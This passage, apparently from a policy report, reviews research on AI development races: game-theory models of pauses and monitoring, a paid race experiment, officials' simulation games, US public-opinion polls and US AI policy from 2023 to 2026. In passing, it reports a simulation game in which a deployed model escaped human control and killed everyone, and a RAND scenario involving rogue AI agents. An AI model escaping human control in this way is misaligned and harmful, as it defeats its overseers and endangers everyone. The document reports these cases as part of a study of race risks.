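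Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once, and permanently, and that suspect their rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection can then make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm would rather see its rival stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

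*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a firm may delay deploying AI to learn from its rivals' experiments. In the model, competition can lead firms to deploy too late or too early, though the advantage of going first pushes them toward deploying too early.

### An agreement between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe from its own systems along the way. The follower starts six months behind.

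The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which slows as the gap between them narrows. Suppose the follower moves at 5 units a month, 4 of them from diffusion. If the leader stops and the gap halves, diffusion supplies only 2 units and the follower's speed falls to 3. Because the follower slows as it catches up, it takes 12 months to erase a six-month lead in Gan's scenario. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated from them that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 81% is not a measurement of China or any other country.

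Both countries can gain by pausing capability research while continuing safety research. In the simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 27% with a 12-month joint pause, and 2.3% with a 36-month one. But each would gain more by advancing in secret.

Gan asks when monitoring can prevent this. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance and 1.0 if both race. If monitors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both race. When the probability of this is *q*, the cheater's expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so compliance is at least as good if *q* is 32% or more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, which limits what it will pay for monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, spending that much buys enough monitoring to reach a 32% chance of detection in 6.89 months.

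The agreement can therefore last only while a cheating follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up. That time shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's models improve, because computing power keeps doubling every six months and a secret program launched later would move faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It reaches 6.89 months after 18.9 months. Beyond that point, the monitoring would cost the countries more than cooperation is worth to them.

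Changing the terms or the rivals moves that date:

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable through month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheater could overtake it.
- If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start at all.
- If both countries commit to the same verified safety research, the date moves to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so worth more.
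- If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the date falls to month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement then can't start unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

The payoffs behind these dates assume a 10% risk of catastrophe under cooperation and 40% in a race. Gan also tried the risks that the simulations produce, 2.3% under cooperation and 80% in a race. With those risks, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than resume racing, so its threat to resume doesn't deter cheating. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the leader's full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the countries gain too little from cooperating to justify the monitoring, and the agreement lasts almost no time at the baseline monitoring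 cost.

Month 18.9 is therefore a poor guide to how long a real treaty could last. The shrinking response time is a more useful result because it holds at every level of similarity between the two countries that Gan tests. It implies that inspectors would have to find violations faster in the second year of a pause than in the first. Even then, the model shows only that cooperation is possible, because racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

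### When caution at home raises global risk

Gan found that a leading state's caution can raise global risk even when that state stays ahead. People who say that one state's caution can endanger everyone usually mean that a careless rival could win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, warns that states willing to abandon safety may be first to build AI that far surpasses humans.

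Two of the domestic rules that Gan tested have this effect. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the hazard below a cap. A research lag requires developers to do their research with a model that is some months old. If the follower is ignored, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. With the follower racing, the global risk rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the lag.

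Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower uses that time to draw close. The world then has two sets of extremely dangerous systems, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Rules that delay the leader earlier, or that add safety research without slowing it, work much better:

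| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part from the leader | Part from the follower | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
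| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

The pause has the lowest risk in the main scenario, but the leader restarts just as the follower catches up, which leaves no time to respond if something goes wrong.

The increase in global risk depends on the strong assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both countries' systems. Under that assumption, a delay by the leader raises the risk because everyone becomes safe later. If each country's systems instead stay dangerous until that country finishes, the last column applies. The ceiling and the lag then no longer raise the global risk, though most of the better rules also achieve much less. The simulations also assume that the follower races whatever the leader does. If it slowed in response, the argument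 against caution would be even weaker.

Gan's results are therefore a reason to choose rules carefully rather than to have none. In the main scenario, three of the cautious policies in the table are far safer than racing at full speed. But the two that backfire might well appeal to a regulator, because they restrict development only when the danger becomes high.

### Competition inside the leading country

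A government may want to slow down while its companies race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through the same transition. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

The difference comes from what a company loses by delaying one more month. Companies deciding together accept the extra month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A company deciding alone requires a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points. The rest of the increase comes from its fear of losing the commercial prize to a competitor.

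Gan didn't measure how strong that fear is. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. The 18 months and the 75% are also assumptions, again from the AI Futures Project. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the contest explains less of the difference. The companies' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers along the way, and that revenue might make real companies less willing to stop improving their products for years.

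One company slowing alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If it cuts research to the jointly best level, its competitors cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Most of this fall comes from the restrained company's own systems, since Gan's formula would still give about 61% if its competitors hadn't slowed at all.

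Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about commitments by a single firm. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, their model implies that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down, and that everyone can end up better off. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual work.

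In Gan's model, whether companies slow down when a rival does depends on the number of companies, *N*. If all start at the same speed and one slows slightly, the others slow only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company would be worth anyway. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that worth, and with five, more than 15 times. A commitment to caution should therefore influence a single rival more reliably than several.

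Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. In a less crowded market it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI less safe. A government that restricts computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market but increase it in a less crowded one.

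Gan applied the model of competing companies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model the companies gain as much from racing as before. Audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise the share used for research from 50% to 75%, a form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found between states. With the same share for safety and a common limit on research, the risk would be 4%. The model can't show how well the audits would work.

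Openness is harder to judge. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the jointly best pace without a rule. But foreign rivals could read the findings too. In the two-country model, halving the rate of diffusion gives the leader about three more months before the follower catches up. Publishing findings may therefore slow companies at home but also shorten the country's lead, leaving it less room to slow down.

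The common rule has a similar problem. The companies' jointly best research share is only 0.06% of computing power, and at that pace a foreign follower would overtake them in about 14 months. The leader must devote at least 0.85% to stay ahead until it finishes. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which lowers the global risk from 80% to 57%, assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. Since 2.5% is still far below 50%, a leading government in Gan's scenario could slow its companies a great deal without losing its lead.

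How much of this applies to the United States depends on how weak the follower is. At the same level of capability, the follower in Gan's model does its own research at 13% of the leader's full speed, as if it had less than 2% of the leader's computing power. That looks low for China, which has dozens of competitive developers. The leader would have less room to slow down against a stronger rival.

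### The case against racing, and the reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a nation's own interest even if it is likely to win. They begin with the view of people who favor racing, then change the payoffs step by step. These are the payoffs to one state:

| | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
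| View of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by doing what the other does. Only the order of the numbers matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their size.

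They give several reasons to place a lower value on racing. Even if engineers learn to make AI do what its developers intend, people could still misuse it, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, or societies could gradually hand power to AI systems. Laws and institutions take time to adapt, and faster AI doesn't speed them up much. If developers move twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous behavior also help little if nobody can stop when a model fails them.

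Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Dominance might require AI many generations ahead of a rival's. A lead that large is hard to keep when states can steal models or sabotage data centers. The higher value of joint restraint in the bottom row depends on cooperation, and perhaps deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend verified agreements but don't estimate how likely such agreements are.

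Their opponents can reply that the rival will race anyway. Most of the danger would then exist whatever this state did, and racing would add only a little to it while greatly reducing the chance of living under the rival's control. Even in the bottom row, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0 against a rival that is certain to race. If those numbers are taken literally, a state should race when it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race.

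*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal version of this reply. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off, because a catastrophe would hit everyone while only the winner gets the prize. If the competitors check each other's research, they slow down at first, but the situation becomes unstable near the end of the race, when one of them might race ahead. Writers who favor racing are often skeptical of treaties for related reasons. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international treaty on safety "fanciful," as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes the case for racing.

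Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They also say that no race to AGI was under way when they wrote in mid-2025, since governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open. That evidence is now well over a year old, and the gap between the leading countries has narrowed.

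Gan's simulations suggest that a leader's own speed can add greatly to the danger, contrary to what the reply assumes. When both states race at full speed, the leader's systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of global risk. A leader that pauses for 12 months to do safety research still finishes first and cuts the global risk to 29%, even though the follower is certain to race. The reply is stronger for a follower, whose own systems cause only 13 points of the risk. It is also stronger for a leader whose rival has similar computing power, because that leader can't pause for nearly as long without losing the lead.

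## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

Formal models show what a player with certain payoffs should do, but real people may act differently. Researchers have paid volunteers to race each other in experiments, put officials and experts through simulated AI crises, and asked the public to weigh safety against speed. These studies don't cover real government decisions, but they test some of the behavior that the models assume.

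### Races in which players copy what works

The main experiment on AI races builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which a population of developers race in pairs. Each developer follows one of three rules: always develop safely, always develop unsafely, or start safely and then copy the rival's last move. Developers who earn less tend to adopt the rules of those who earn more, with some random errors, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Over time, one rule becomes common.

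Safe development takes *W* rounds to reach a prize *B*. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast, but carries a probability *p* of losing everything. If the race is short and the prize is large, payments along the way hardly matter, and developers earn roughly these amounts per round:

- Two safe developers tie and split the prize, which gives each *B*/2*W*.
- Two unsafe developers also tie, but sooner, and each averages *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/2*W*.
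- An unsafe developer beats a safe one and averages *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/*W*. The safe one gets nothing.

Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But whether safety spreads depends on how each rule does against a mixture of rivals. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe developers average *B*/4*W* and unsafe ones average 3*s*(1 − *p*)*B*/4*W*, so others will copy the safe ones only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

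If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. There, all developers would earn more if everyone were safe, but unsafe development takes over anyway. Above 78%, the danger is enough to deter developers from cutting corners. Below 33%, they all earn more by taking the risk, so in the model a safety rule would only make them poorer. However, the model counts only the developers' own earnings and leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

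The conclusions change if the prize is far away and gains along the way matter more. Safe development can then spread even where the risk is so low that everyone would be better off taking it. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in those conditions. A regulator who misjudged how close the prize was could choose the wrong policy.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) varied which developers competed with each other. Unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few. Arranging developers on a regular grid made almost no difference. This result could matter for an industry with many firms, but it is less relevant to a contest between two leading states.

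### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this kind of race into a game for real people. They recruited participants online and analyzed the choices of 338, whose average age was about 28 and 44% of whom were South African. Software matched each participant with a stranger, and both took the role of a company racing for technological supremacy. The rules were:

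- In each round, both players choose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps.
- Two safe moves earn each player 1 point, and two unsafe moves earn each player 2. If only one player moves unsafely, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round.
- The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2. If they tie, they split the prize.
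- A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Both players could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' choices among gambles in a separate task to predict how often they moved unsafely. The data supported neither hypothesis. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, and players took somewhat more risk in it.

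| Maximum private risk | Participants | Unsafe moves, from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The evolutionary model predicts a larger difference. With the experiment's payoffs and average length of nine rounds, the two thresholds are about 13% and 66%, so safe play should have an advantage at 90% but not at 60%.

The payoffs suggest one reason why players behaved so similarly. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always moves safely. A player who also always moves safely ties and earns 59 points. A single unsafe move wins the race and raises the player's average earnings to 103 points if the maximum risk is 60% and to 99 if it is 90%. The maximum risk hardly matters to a player who makes only one unsafe move, whereas a player who always moves unsafely would average 49 points at 60% and 12 at 90%. Few real precautions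 are like this, since a country is unlikely to win an AI race by skipping one test.

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how players reacted from round to round. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rival. In the fullest model, players who had just moved safely had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to an unsafe move if their rival had just moved unsafely (coefficient 0.607). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, the chance of an unsafe one would rise from 50% to about 65%.

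The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, the coefficient is only 0.282, or about 1.3 times the odds, and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than reactions to the last move. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that a player's previous moves influence the rival's, so these associations don't isolate cause and effect.

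The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is even weaker, although the paper's title refers to this effect. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048). This result is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move. After the other three combinations of moves, the estimated effect of being ahead is close to zero or in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a capable follower will cut corners.

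Fernández Domingos and Han then revised the evolutionary model by adding a strategy in which a player starts unsafely and then copies the rival. The revised model reproduces the pattern across the three risk levels, but they built it after seeing how people played. It also fits best when its simulated players respond only weakly to differences in earnings, so the match is weak evidence of why people made their choices.

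The experiment never varied the amount of competition, which is its largest gap for questions about states. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, so there is no comparison group of people playing alone. The experiment can suggest how people behave within a race, but it can't show that racing made them take more risk. The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds, without advisers, voters or laws to restrain them.

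The risk was also private and fell only on players who won or tied, so a player certain to lose risked nothing by moving unsafely. A state losing an AI race would still suffer from a disaster that harmed everyone, which might make it more careful than these players. But a state that shares the harm with others bears only part of the harm from its own shortcuts, and the experiment also leaves out that temptation to take them.

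Older experiments on tournaments did vary the competition. In their summary of these experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risk when a contest is closer to winner-take-all, when risk improves their relative performance, or when they have little chance of winning. The effects also depend on gender, past results and the details of the contest. These experiments are better evidence that competition itself changes behavior, but their participants usually risk their own results, not other people's safety. The finding about likely losers also differs from the model of Stafford and colleagues, in which a follower with no real chance of winning waits. A contestant who is likely to lose anyway risks little by taking a long shot, whereas in the model a long shot could cause a disaster for both states.

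### Officials and experts in simulated crises

Simulation games involve people closer to government and give them harder choices. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, four teams typically play governments, such as China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

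TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. When human-level AI came within reach, no team was spending anything on safety research. In the game's version of 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and killed everyone.

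The organizers believe that very powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous, and they wrote the rules accordingly, so the game's ending is not evidence about the real world. They also run the game partly to communicate urgency. The players' choices are more informative. People who knew the subject well put all their resources into capabilities, even though they could have funded safety. But this was one session with 12 people, in a game about a race, and players may take risks in a fictional world that officials would not take in reality.

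RAND has run shorter exercises in which participants advise the president during an AI crisis. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six of the runs. In these, participants first learned that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

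Participants responded differently to the same news. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought that whoever had AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Many also favored capital investment and looser energy regulation.

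This fits the race models, in which the value of winning matters as much as the closeness of the race. It also suggests that officials could disagree about racing mainly because they disagree about what the winner gets. Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. Still, all six runs began with a Chinese crash program, so they can't show what the same people would have advised without one. China's moves were also scripted, so participants couldn't learn whether Beijing would slow down if Washington did.

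Other RAND scenarios focus on different dangers. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the threat comes from rogue AI agents. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials. In that scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. An official who spends two hours on a pandemic will naturally think about AI differently from one who spends them on a Chinese crash program. RAND could measure that difference by giving similar groups the same domestic crisis and mentioning the Chinese program to only half of them.

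Officials in countries far from the frontier of AI development also fear falling behind. In 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office. The resulting paper, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists national decline through slow adoption of AI among the risks to security. A country with no hope of building the best models can still worry about this, so its officials might want to move faster even if they were not competing for first place.

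The most relevant games may be the ones that governments keep secret. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told TIME that in 2022 the White House began planning for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other, but the details remain classified.

### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

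RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people that spring. 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. 72% also rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. People who were more familiar with AI placed more importance on American leadership but were no more worried about China's. RAND infers that many people value leadership for the opportunities AI offers, and that worry about China comes from a more general rivalry.

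Support looks weaker when people choose from verbal answers instead of a numerical scale. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on 3,488 adults surveyed in June, 43% said that it was "extremely" or "very" important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54% to 34%), and people over 64 were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56% to 26%).

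Americans also want safety rules, and most still want them when asked to accept slower AI development in return. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in technology, surveyed a national sample in 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep its rules on safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly." Only 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. But 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views.

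Other pollsters named China in the question. A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 set a careful approach against rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025). Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might cause the country to lose its lead. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave likely voters arguments for and against regulation before they chose. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) lists ceding ground to China among the arguments against, and *The AI Safety Majority* gives the results.

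| Source | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China | Put keeping the lead first | A majority for stricter rules |
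| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |

Sponsors and wording affect such numbers. The AI Policy Institute used an opt-in panel of 1,007 people, and "no regulation" is a weak alternative to test against. Its respondents also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%, so most didn't want the greatest possible caution. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar ranking from a poll for a coalition of creative organizations, which has its own interest in AI rules. But the Gallup survey had a partner that wants the United States to compete, and Fox News has no obvious reason to favor regulation, so sponsorship probably doesn't fully explain the preference for caution.

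It is much harder to say what voters would give up. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or of five years, and the lead that the country might "potentially" lose could be small. Many respondents may also think they would give up little or nothing by risking the American lead, because they believe it is small or doesn't exist. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and the rest were undecided or thought the two were even.

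These polls therefore show which of two goals respondents rank higher, but not how much risk they would tolerate. To measure that, a pollster would have to put numbers on both the danger and the gain. For example, the pollster could ask whether respondents would accept a six-month delay that cut the chance of a major AI disaster from 5% to 2% but raised China's chance of leading from 20% to 40%. Varying the numbers would show where people change their minds. The answers might be unstable, since few people have thought about such odds, but they would be more informative about the trade-off than another poll in which a large majority favors "safety."

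### Does mentioning a rival change the answer?

The best way to test whether mentioning a rival changes people's answers would be to ask everyone in a sample the same question, but tell only a randomly chosen half about the rival. Comparing separate polls is a poor substitute. The Fox News question mentioned China and the Gallup question didn't, yet about 80% of respondents chose caution in both polls. About 20% chose speed in the Fox News poll, compared with 9% in Gallup's. The mention of China could explain that difference, but 11% of Gallup's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the Fox News poll chose either caution or speed.

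GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey experiment from before ChatGPT, examined how Americans respond to different arguments about an arms race with China. It concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. AI was then a remote issue for most people, so the study would need repeating before anyone applied its findings to voters now.

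The best recent experiment tests how people weigh safety against innovation, not against a rival's lead. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. Each proposal promoted either innovation or safety, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

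Proposals that promoted safety won about 56% of the time, against 44% for the others. This 12-point difference was about four times the effect of either other feature. The gap is much narrower than in the American polls, partly because respondents were also judging other features. Some pairs presumably had the same objective too, which would pull the average toward 50%. The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, although one might expect rivalry to weaken it most in warfare.

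The differences between countries don't match their positions in the AI race. The preference for safety was strongest in the United States, which leads the race, and in the United Kingdom and Germany, which are well behind. It was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth from technology. Rivalry could also contribute in China, but one would then expect it to have a similar effect in the United States. Chinese respondents were still among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, so support for regulation doesn't always come with a clear preference for safety.

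The effect of competition may be clearer in attitudes to international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation. People in the two leading countries may not want to be bound by rules that others help write, though large countries often take that view on other subjects.

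None of this explains why a government would take more risk than its citizens want. Lundgren and Tallberg found that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and industry leadership, was the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. They also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others did. Officials mostly come from that group, but its views are only a rough guide to theirs. Officials may also know more about the rival, hear more from companies, or expect voters to punish them more for losing the lead than for failing to adopt a safety rule. Polls of the public can't distinguish between these explanations, but they make it unlikely that American leaders loosened AI rules because most voters asked them to.

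## What the United States and China have done under pressure

Most American voters didn't ask for looser AI rules, so the explanation has to come from the officials who loosened them. They usually gave a reason for each decision, but an official who dislikes a rule can always cite competition with China, so each reason needs to be checked against what happened just before the decision.

### American decisions from 2023 to 2025

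In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that many operations at the time. Biden's stated reason was that the United States had to manage AI's risks to enjoy its benefits. The order gave the government no power to stop a release.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The Republican platform had promised the revocation in July 2024. It said Biden's order "hinders AI innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology, and that passage didn't mention China. Three days after the revocation, a new order called existing AI policies barriers to innovation and made American "dominance" the goal. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of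 the revocation, so R1 can't explain a decision promised six months earlier. R1 performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public model, and a week after its release Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

By July 2025 rivalry had become the main justification for US AI policy. The White House titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race* and argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It recommended removing rules that slowed AI and building data centers faster, but it also called for government tests of frontier models and more research into controlling them.

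The administration also tried to stop US states from writing their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. He said in the order that American companies couldn't win if they had to follow fifty different sets of rules.

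U.S. states passed AI safety laws anyway. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because it might hold back innovation. A year later he signed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, days after Trump's order.

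California and New York faced the same Chinese competitors as the federal government but chose more caution. One possible reason is that Democrats govern both states. Another is that governors are not responsible for foreign policy, and a state gets only part of what the country gains from leading in AI. Newsom's veto shows that a state can also decide not to regulate for fear of losing innovation, without any argument about China.

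### Hacking changes federal policy

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyber exploits. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before releasing them. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a sharp change of direction. The order also aimed to strengthen cyber defenses and enforcement of cybercrime laws (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It asks companies for more than Biden's order did, since early access reveals more than a report, but the framework is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

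In *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, a commentary in a Chinese military newspaper, Wang (2026) says that an earlier draft of the US executive order on AI allowed 90 days for the review, that some people in the industry pressed for 14, and that the White House settled on 30. If these figures are right, the White House made about four-fifths of the cut that those people wanted (60 of 76 days). Wang also says that the administration postponed the signing from late May. The commentary suggests several motives, including public protest, divisions among Republicans and great-power competition, but a Chinese military newspaper is a poor source on motives inside the White House. Wang doesn't link the cut to any particular Chinese advance.

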